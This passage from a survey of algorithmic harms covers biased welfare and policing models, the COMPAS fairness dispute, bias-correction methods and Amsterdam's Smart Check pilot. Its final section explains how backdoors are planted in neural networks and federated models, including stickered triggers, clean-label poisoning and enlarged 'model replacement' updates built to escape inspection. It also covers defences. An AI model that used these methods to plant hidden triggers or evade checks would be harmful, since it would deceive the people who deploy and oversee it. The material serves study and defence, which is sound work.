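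That result deserves some caution because the office was investigating itself and the comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable. Two professors did review the method and the findings. The study also left out findings of intent or gross negligence, which were among the most damaging decisions an official could make and allowed the office to refuse a family a personal repayment plan. Officials made 3,085 such findings among about 26,000 childcare claims that the model had selected, and nobody has the corresponding figure for other checks.

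The same study provides the best available evidence of how much the model contributed to the scandal. The model selected nearly 93,000 claims from more than 80,000 people, and officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. About 5,500 of these people are recognised victims of the scandal. If tens of thousands of parents were wronged, officials probably found most of them in some other way. Other investigators also received the model's scores, which the government at first denied, so the model may have influenced more than the claims it selected. On this evidence, the law and the officials who applied it caused most of the financial ruin, while the model made some groups more likely to be investigated.

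The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia have continued since the Dutch case to use benefit-fraud detection software that campaigners and journalists say appears to flag certain groups disproportionately.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The Dutch model was also trained on claims that it had selected and officials had checked. The benefits office limited this feedback by also checking some claims at random. Police forces that use software to decide where to patrol may have no similar safeguard. Officers record the crimes they find where they are sent, and the software uses those records to decide where to send officers next.

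*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the problem using two districts, with police dividing their patrols in proportion to the crimes already on record. Suppose North and South have the same amount of crime, and one patrol in ten discovers an incident in either. North starts with more records only because the police used to go there more often.

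| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents on record at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols sent, out of 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| New incidents found | 60 | 40 |
| Incidents on record afterwards | 120 | 80 |

North still has 60 per cent of the records and will get 60 per cent of the next 1,000 patrols. The software never corrects for the fact that the districts are equal, and the additional data makes its error look better supported. In reality, chance would move the split up or down before it settled, but the probability of it settling at any given level depends only on the starting records, not on crime. A force that sent every patrol to the district with more records would do worse, because it would find 100 new incidents in North and none in South, raising North's share from 60 to 80 per cent in one round.

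The system also exaggerates small real differences between districts. If a patrol finds crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the second district's share of new records is always slightly larger than its share of patrols. The gap therefore grows every round, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the system eventually sends every patrol there. Adding crimes reported by residents weakens this effect, because those reports do not depend on patrols, but does not remove it.

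In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived. They based the estimates on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as places outside them.

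Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. To test for feedback, they assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of crimes found in a targeted place by 20 per cent and fed those crimes back into the algorithm. Its predictions for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

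The study was a computer simulation and, as The Markup (2021) notes, did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether their software or human analysts chose the places to patrol. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but both may have relied on the same skewed records.

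Lum answered other objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Critics pointed out that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent measure of it, which most crimes lack. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live doesn't exactly show where offences occur. Lum conceded the point but argued that most drug use takes place indoors, and that the feedback simulation works whether or not the map is accurate. Her reply is persuasive about the feedback mechanism, but the size of the racial gap in Oakland still depends on the map's accuracy.

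Ensign and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no access to the vendor's software. The more patrols a district receives, the larger the share of patrol-discovered incidents the police should leave out of the training data. In the example above, they would keep 40 per cent of the 60 new incidents from North and 60 per cent of the 40 from South. That leaves 24 from each, which reflects the equal crime in the two districts, and over many rounds the patrols would move towards an even split. When the researchers simulated PredPol with Oakland data, the correction brought its predictions close to the right ratio, though they still fluctuated a good deal.

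The remedy assumes that patrols are equally likely to record a given offence in either district. If officers in North stop more people or write down offences that officers in South ignore, the corrected data will still exaggerate crime in North. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail, and that the police would need a better model of how crimes get into the records.

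## Measuring and correcting bias in training data, from 2009

Computer scientists have published methods for correcting discriminatory models since 2009. Anyone correcting a model must first decide how to measure bias, and reasonable measures can give conflicting results. The best-known disagreement began in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. Its critics and its maker studied the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions about whether it was biased. Researchers then proved that both sets of figures could be correct at the same time.

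### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a Northpointe product, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based partly on questionnaire answers. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters searched public records for new arrests over the following two years, counted these as reoffending, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk.

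| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score, was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for White defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low score, was 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for White defendants.

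Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. In ProPublica's own table, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of White defendants with such a score reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also reanalysed the data. According to CJI, the institute where Bechtel worked, they found no evidence that the scores predicted reoffending differently by race. ProPublica answered that the tool might serve its customers, mainly judges, but looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

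*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data set that neither side had noticed at first. The error kept too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. It also inflated the 63 and 59 per cent figures, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

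### Three measures that conflict

The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. A third, demographic parity, is also common in research on hiring and lending.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people the model selects |
| Equalised odds | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
| Predictive parity | The share of selected people for whom the prediction comes true (the positive predictive value, or PPV) |

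ProPublica complained that COMPAS violated equalised odds, and Northpointe replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Neither argued for demographic parity, which would have required COMPAS to rate the same share of each group as higher risk. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, identify two faults in that measure. A lender could satisfy it by choosing reliable borrowers from one group and unreliable ones from the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, a model that predicted every repayment correctly would violate the measure.

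A tool can rarely meet both equalised odds and predictive parity, as a short calculation shows. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 in the first and 400 in the second will reoffend. A tool that misses 35 per cent of the reoffenders in each group correctly flags 325 people in the first and 260 in the second. For 60 per cent of its flags to be correct in both groups, it must flag about 542 people in the first and 433 in the second. It therefore wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 people in the first group who would not have reoffended, and about 173 of the 600 in the second. These false positive rates of about 43 and 29 per cent violate equalised odds, even though the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

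Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation, in which *p* is the group's base rate (the share of its members who reoffend), and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the Broward County data, the reoffending rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates only by making the flags less reliable for one group or by missing more of that group's reoffenders.

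Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. A given score should mean the same probability of reoffending in each group, people who will reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who will not. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including by human judges.

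The most important measure depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives higher-risk defendants longer sentences. If the rule added a year, Black defendants in Broward County who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months more than White defendants who would not have reoffended. When a high score brings extra help, as in the hospital programme, a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm.

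Both proofs also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. ProPublica could count only arrests, which may partly reflect policing, as in Oakland. If so, equalising any of these measures would equalise the wrong quantity.

### Why deleting the protected trait fails

The most obvious correction is to remove race or sex from the data before training. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) tested this by training a model on four data sets, with and without the protected trait. They measured discrimination as the percentage-point gap between two groups' shares of favourable predictions.

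| Data set | Gap with the trait | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| US census income | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| US communities and crime | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.9 | 17.9 |

Deletion halved the gap in the Dutch census data but barely changed it in the other three datasets. As in the hiring example, proxies remained, such as the values "husband" and "wife" in the US census data.

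Deleting the trait also makes the remaining bias harder to find, because all three measures require knowing who belongs to which group. A developer can instead keep the trait for training and testing but withhold it from the finished model.

### Correction before training

Reweighing, one of the methods that Kamiran and Calders studied, leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts in training. Each record gets this weight:

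weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

The weight is the share of records that would have a given combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Suppose a company hired 30 of 50 male applicants and 10 of 50 female applicants. Women are half the applicants and 40 per cent of all applicants were hired, so hired women should make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of the records. They make up 10 per cent, so each hired woman's record gets a weight of 2.

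| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Women rejected | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men rejected | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |

In the weighted data, 20 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men get the job, so inferring an applicant's sex does less to improve a model's predictions. The method doubles the influence of the ten women the company hired, but it does not identify the women the company should have hired. It also treats the whole original gap in hiring rates as unjustified, whatever its cause.

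Kamiran and Calders also tried a more intrusive method, which they call massaging. A preliminary model ranks the applicants, and the developer then swaps the labels of those nearest the borderline. In this example, the ten highest-ranked rejected women would become "hired" and the ten lowest-ranked hired men "rejected". This concentrates the correction where prejudice could most easily have changed the decision, but it means training on records that the developer has altered.

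### Correction during and after training

A developer who controls the training process can build fairness into the goal that training pursues. The simplest way is to penalise the gap between groups along with the ordinary prediction error:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ makes the gap smaller but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Adversarial training replaces the fixed penalty with a second model. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), the second model is trained to predict each person's protected trait from the first model's predictions, and the first model is penalized whenever the second succeeds. The first model therefore learns to make predictions that reveal less about the trait. A customer that rents a finished model can't use either technique, because both require access to the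 model's training.

The third option is to leave the model alone and change how its scores lead to decisions. Hardt and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cut-off for everyone, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify for a loan than White or Asian people who would have repaid. Setting a separate cut-off for each group can remove that gap. Hardt and colleagues call the result equal opportunity, a looser version of equalised odds that requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Full equalised odds is harder to achieve, and in their example it took two cut-offs for each group and a lottery for the people between them.

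Hardt and colleagues also estimated how much profit a lender would make under each rule if it broke even when 82 per cent of borrowers repaid. The lender would earn 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit with a single cut-off, 92.8 per cent with equal opportunity, 80.2 per cent with equalised odds and 69.8 per cent with demographic parity. The calculation is only illustrative, partly because it counts a default on any of a person's accounts rather than on the new loan. The researchers see an advantage in making the lender bear the lost profit, because it can reduce the loss by improving its predictions for the groups it currently understands least.

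Group-specific thresholds raise a legal problem because two applicants with the same score can get different decisions based on their race. Kamiran and Calders note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids racial discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. They also cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, even though men had more road accidents. Reweighing may be easier to defend because the finished model can apply one rule to everybody without seeing the protected trait.

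Researchers disagree about the best stage at which to correct bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that correction during training typically gives the best balance between fairness and accuracy, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes such methods as powerful. But *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) trained more than 11,000 models for 11 tasks and found that, in every case, adjusting the most accurate model after training could match the best available balance between accuracy and equal error rates. The more complicated methods are therefore hard to justify where the law permits group-specific thresholds, but this result does not help developers who are barred from using the protected trait in decisions.

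### Who gains and who loses

Recent comparisons measure what happens to each group as well as the size of the gap between groups. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, including reweighing, adversarial training and an equalised-odds correction, on 44 tasks from five data sets about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and medical need. Disadvantaged groups usually gained, but advantaged groups lost. Depending on the method, the share of disadvantaged people who got a favourable decision rose strongly in 37.5 to 84.4 per cent of tasks, while the share of advantaged people who got one fell strongly in 31.3 to 62.5 per cent.

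Chen and colleagues then applied the best recent method only to the disadvantaged groups. This kept most of the benefit without the loss, and raised the overall share of favourable decisions by an average of just one percentage point compared with applying it to everyone. A lender may be able to approve slightly more loans, but an employer with one vacancy cannot hire more people. Treating applicants differently by group also brings back the legal problem.

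Narla tested group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations, in fields such as lending, criminal justice and education. The thresholds reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it originally exceeded 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 5 points. The five large gaps that the thresholds had failed to reduce all shrank when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. Four cases are too few to show how often the method widens a small gap, but they are a good reason to measure the gap before correcting it.

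The clearest warning is about reweighing. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 data sets in which they knew every person's true condition. In the worst case, a minority made up a fifth of the population and had an illness rate of 13.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for everyone else. Reweighing brought the two groups' false negative rates closer together, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more sick people in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 additional missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

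Reweighing hides illness if the minority's higher rate is real, but it may partly correct the error if a group's rate looks low only because doctors seldom test its members. Ionescu and colleagues give postnatal depression as an example where researchers still dispute which is true.

The fairness measures cannot settle such disputes. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary lenders. For the first lender, the most accurate score uses ethnicity, or something closely tied to it such as the language a family speaks at home. For the second, it uses wealth, which differs between ethnic groups but directly affects whether people can repay. The first looks like profiling and the second much less so, yet both can produce the same statistics on ethnicity, score and repayment. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know where the data came from and what each column means.

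A datasheet can supply some of that information. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. The people who create a dataset answer standard questions about why they collected it, whom it includes, how they gathered, labelled and cleaned the records, and which uses it suits. A datasheet does not correct bias by itself, and its value depends on candid answers. But a hospital could learn from one that a measure of "need" is really a record of insurance payments, and researchers could learn how a newsroom decided which defendants to keep in its file.

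### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighing on real welfare applicants. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out applications that deserved investigation. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of cases. The city gave its code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and ran the reporters' tests on personal data that it could not legally share. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the resulting article, a joint project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

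The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets and previous benefits but not nationality, sex or age, and the team also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The labels were less reliable. The city admitted that deciding which cases were "worthy of investigation" involved subjective judgement. More than half the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

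The original model's results, in per cent, reproduce the COMPAS conflict:

| | Dutch nationality | No Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| All applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Applicants not needing investigation whom it flagged | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for people without Dutch nationality, and the last row shows one for Dutch nationals. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged (the second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

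The city's measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate in the third row, but it divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigation. In these data, such people made up a larger share of applicants without Dutch nationality than of Dutch nationals. If both groups had reached 15 per cent on the city's measure, an applicant without Dutch nationality who needed no investigation would still have had about a 37 per cent chance of a flag, compared with 28 per cent for a Dutch national in the same position.

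The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not an input to the model. Caseworkers had a different bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

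To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Among cases labelled as worthy of investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. The model then wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally, but Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong. It also increased the disadvantage for full-time parents, a disadvantage the city had not examined.

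In 2023 Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for the model, one employee confirmed that a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The pilot failed on both of the city's aims. Investigations mostly increased, and they were about as likely to find something as those chosen by caseworkers. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

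Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low, which is plausible because so many training cases carried the "worthy" label. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer flags but would not necessarily have removed the new bias. Chance may have contributed, since the groups in the pilot were small. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test. The pilot does show that equal results on old applications did not guarantee equal results on new ones.

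In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use.

### Whether to correct or not to build

Some of the people who worked on Smart Check thought the city gave up too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that stopping also meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. This is a serious argument for statistical correction. Developers can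 test a model on thousands of old cases before it affects anybody, and the city discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it needed something to compare the model with.

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates who advise the city, had asked the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says the council had always considered the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory too. It objected that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running every applicant through a risk model was disproportionate. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and it can delay money that a family needs.

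Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned before the pilot that equal treatment by nationality could conceal unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postcodes. The worse results for parents support his general point. More testing could reveal some of these problems, but the groups quickly become too small for reliable statistics. He also objected to judging people by data on others' past behavior, an objection that no choice of weights can resolve.

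In the case of Smart Check, the council's argument seems stronger. Reweighing can spread wrongful investigations more evenly, but it does not make them less intrusive or fraud more common. The city could have justified the model if its use had spared many honest applicants an investigation, but in the pilot it did not. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would still need testing for bias, since it could overlook some groups, but a false positive might only mean that somebody receives an unnecessary letter.

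## Backdoors in neural networks and in shared training, 2017–2022

Amsterdam found the faults in Smart Check by running the model on real applications and counting the mistakes. Such a test does not expose a backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger appears. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers worked out how to plant backdoors in neural networks, including networks that many people train together, and disagreed about how easy this would be outside a laboratory.

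### A sticker on a stop sign

The best-known attack on SpamBayes made the filter so unreliable overall that its owner would switch it off. A customer who tests a new model before using it would reject one that unreliable, so Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, designed an attack that leaves the model able to pass the test. Their attacker is either a company that the customer pays to train a network or someone who uploads a trained network for others to download. Both have far more power than a spammer because they control the training process as well as the data.

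The main experiment used 8,612 American road images and a network that sorted signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues added copies of some images in which the sign had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits. They trained three networks, each with a different sticker. The results are in per cent:

| | Honest network | Sticker 1 | Sticker 2 | Sticker 3 |
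|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal signs classified correctly | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Normal speed-limit signs classified correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Overall accuracy on normal signs hardly changed, so a customer who checked only that figure would have accepted any of the three networks. One network lost 12 percentage points on speed-limit signs (second row), and a customer who tested each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. But that customer would have had no network without a backdoor for comparison, and the result would not have revealed that stickers triggered the backdoor.

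An attack success rate needs to be compared with results from a clean model. The table lacks this comparison, but a related experiment includes one. The sticker in that experiment was meant to make the network give any wrong answer. The backdoored network classified only 1.3 per cent of stickered signs correctly, compared with 82.0 per cent for the clean network, so most of the errors came from the backdoor rather than the sticker itself. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. One photograph can't show how the network would perform in a moving car, whose camera would see the sign many times from different distances.

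Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining for a new task. They took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. The resulting network was slightly more accurate on normal Swedish signs than one retrained from a clean American network (74.9 per cent compared with 72.7), but less accurate on signs with stickers (61.6 per cent compared with 70.2). The more widely quoted drop of 25 points comes from a version in which the researchers strengthened the backdoor before retraining. Accuracy then fell to 45.1 per cent on signs with stickers, but it also fell to 68.3 per cent on normal signs. The backdoor that survived retraining caused more mistakes but, unlike the original, did not let the attacker choose which ones.

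The backdoor survived because it was in the layers that process the image, which people commonly leave unchanged when they adapt a network to a similar task. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in those layers that became active only when a sticker was present. They also looked at how people obtained networks from the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular download collection, and concluded that an attacker would often have had a chance to substitute a backdoored one.

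### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looked through the training images for the stop-sign attack could have found stop signs labelled as speed limits. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes a backdoor that avoids such mislabelling by using *correctly labelled poison*. In this kind of attack, the attacker adds a faint pattern to some images of one class and leaves their labels alone. If the pattern appears only on speed-limit signs, the network learns to treat it as evidence of a speed limit. When the pattern later appears on a stop sign, it pushes the network towards classifying the sign as a speed limit.

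This is harder than using false labels, because the network can recognise a correctly labelled speed-limit sign by its ordinary features and is therefore less likely to learn the pattern. A related method needs no trigger. The attacker alters a correctly labelled image so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong, but the network's internal representation of it becomes similar to that of a particular image the attacker wants misclassified later. The attack on a rival's bid in the spam experiments also used correct labels and had a single future target.

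Labelling poisoned examples correctly helps an attacker only if somebody checks the labels. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues make this point in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) about organisations such as banks, which can inspect the records their customers supply and remove mislabelled ones. When the training examples stay on people's phones, nobody else can inspect them, so the attacker has no reason to avoid false labels.

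### Poisoning without a shared data set

Phones hold a lot of useful training data, such as what people type, that their owners may not want to share. Federated learning trains a model on such data without collecting it. A central server sends the current model to randomly selected participants. Each participant trains it on private data and returns an update, which is the change in the weights. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and begins another round. Shejwalkar and colleagues list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk predictions at the Chinese bank WeBank among the applications of federated learning.

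A participant in federated learning can poison the shared model without touching anyone else's data, because the server cannot check how each participant produced the update they submit. Training on poisoned examples achieves little by itself, since the server averages the resulting update with many honest ones. If ten people take part and one wants to move a weight by 1, an update of 1 moves it by only 0.1, while an update of 10 would have the full effect. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls the use of enlarged updates "model replacement", because the attacker's version can largely take the place of the shared model.

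The researchers tested the attack on image recognition and on a program that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The trigger could be an ordinary feature of the input, such as a racing stripe on a car or the beginning of a particular sentence, so innocent users would set it off. An attacker whom the server selected for a single round could make the shared model give the planted answer every time immediately after that round. In the word-prediction test, which had 80,000 participants, 8 attackers who manipulated their updates made the backdoor work 50 per cent of the time. Attackers who could only poison their own training data needed 400 participants for the same result.

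Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, reached a similar conclusion from an attack with a narrower aim. One of ten participants tried to make the shared model mistake one picture of a sandal for a trainer. After three rounds the model did so with high confidence, while still learning to classify other clothes well. A server that examined each update could have caught the simplest version of this attack in every round, because the update made the model less accurate on test images and looked statistically unusual. Bhagoji and colleagues then had the attacker also train for normal accuracy and a normal-looking update. This version escaped detection in almost all rounds.

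The two teams disagree about how long such an attack lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that Bhagoji's attacker must take part in every round, because honest updates otherwise erase the planted mistake. They maintain that their own backdoor persists for many rounds after the attacker takes part in only one. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) raises doubts about both attacks. It describes model replacement as less realistic in practical systems, partly because the attacker has to wait until training is almost complete, and warns that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade.

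### Finding the poison or removing its effect

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoor defences that remove suspicious examples before the final training from those that limit the influence of poison during training and those that examine or repair the finished model. The classic methods for neural networks each look for a different trace of the backdoor.

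Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for the poisoned examples. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and records how it represents each example internally, as a long list of numbers. Within each class, the defender finds the direction in which these representations vary most and gives every example a score:

score = (distance from the class average along that direction)²

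If poisoned images share a trigger that the network has learned to recognise, they tend to lie far out in the same direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. This requires access to the training data, so it doesn't help a customer who has downloaded only the finished network. It also fails if the poisoned examples don't stand out in this way, and it will remove some unusual but clean examples.

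Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor by searching for its trigger. For each possible label, the defender looks for the smallest change that would make the network give that label to almost any image. This change should normally be large. If a small patch is enough to make the network label every sign a speed limit, and no other label is as easy to produce, the network probably has a backdoor and the patch approximates its trigger. The search needs the network's weights and some clean images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the method suits image classifiers with few labels and triggers made of pixels. Their word predictor had thousands of possible outputs, and the racing stripe in their image attack is not a fixed patch. Later scanners for language models had to solve a similar problem with text.

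Fine-pruning tries to remove the backdoor without finding the poison or the trigger. It builds on the observation in *BadNets* that some neurons respond only to the sticker. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes neurons that stay largely inactive, and trains the rest a little more on clean data to restore any lost accuracy. An attacker who knows about this defence can train the network so that the backdoor depends on neurons the network also uses for normal images. Deleting those neurons would make the network less accurate on normal images.

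Federated learning makes all three methods difficult to use, because the server has no training examples to examine and the attacker may return in a later round. Researchers have therefore concentrated on how the server combines updates. Suppose five participants send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 for the same weight. The mean is 10.8, so one participant has determined the result. Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme values can't control:

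| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the updates and divides by their number | 10.8 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Discards the highest and lowest values, then averages the rest | 1.03 |
| Krum | Chooses the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |

The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately, so the new model may combine values from many participants, whereas Krum compares complete updates and adopts one of them whole. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the calculation. With *m* participants, at most *c* of them malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its *m* − *c* − 2 nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the smallest total. In the example above, with one attacker, each update has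 two such neighbours, and the total is 0.01 for an update of 1.0 and about 4,792 for the update of 50.

These rules can also exclude updates from honest participants. Suppose nine phones are training a shared keyboard model, and one weight helps predict Welsh words. Seven owners write only in English and send 0 for that weight, while two write in Welsh and send 3. The mean is 0.67, so the keyboard learns some Welsh. The median is 0, a trimmed mean that discards two values at each end is also 0, and Krum selects an English-speaking owner's update. All these rules discount updates that are far from the others, so they do a poor job of distinguishing attackers from honest members of a minority.

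Experiments confirm that these rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking, although the loss depends heavily on the rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided a standard image collection unevenly among 1,000 simulated participants, none of them malicious. The ordinary mean and the trimmed mean each produced a model with 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.2 per cent for the median and only 46.9 per cent for Krum. These figures are averages over all participants, so an unchanged average could hide a serious loss for a small group, as with the face-classification products. Bhagoji and colleagues also warn that a server that limits unusual updates too strictly may reject honest ones, because people's data naturally differ.

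An operator may also have to choose between inspecting participants' updates for attacks and protecting participants' privacy. An update can reveal information about the data used to compute it, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no individual one. The server then cannot sort the updates, trim them or measure the distances between them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider this a basic obstacle to detecting their attack.

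### How many phones an attacker needs

Fang and colleagues tested whether robust averaging works when the attacker knows about it. An update of 50 is easy to discard, so their attacker sends values at the edge of the honest range, or slightly beyond it, always pushing the model away from the direction in which it would otherwise improve. Suppose five honest participants send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with a median of 1.0. If two attackers send 0.5, the median of all seven becomes 0.8. The change is small, but it recurs for every weight in every round. If all the honest participants had sent 1.0, the same attackers would not have moved the median. An attacker can shift the result further when participants differ more, and federated learning is attractive because it reaches many different people.

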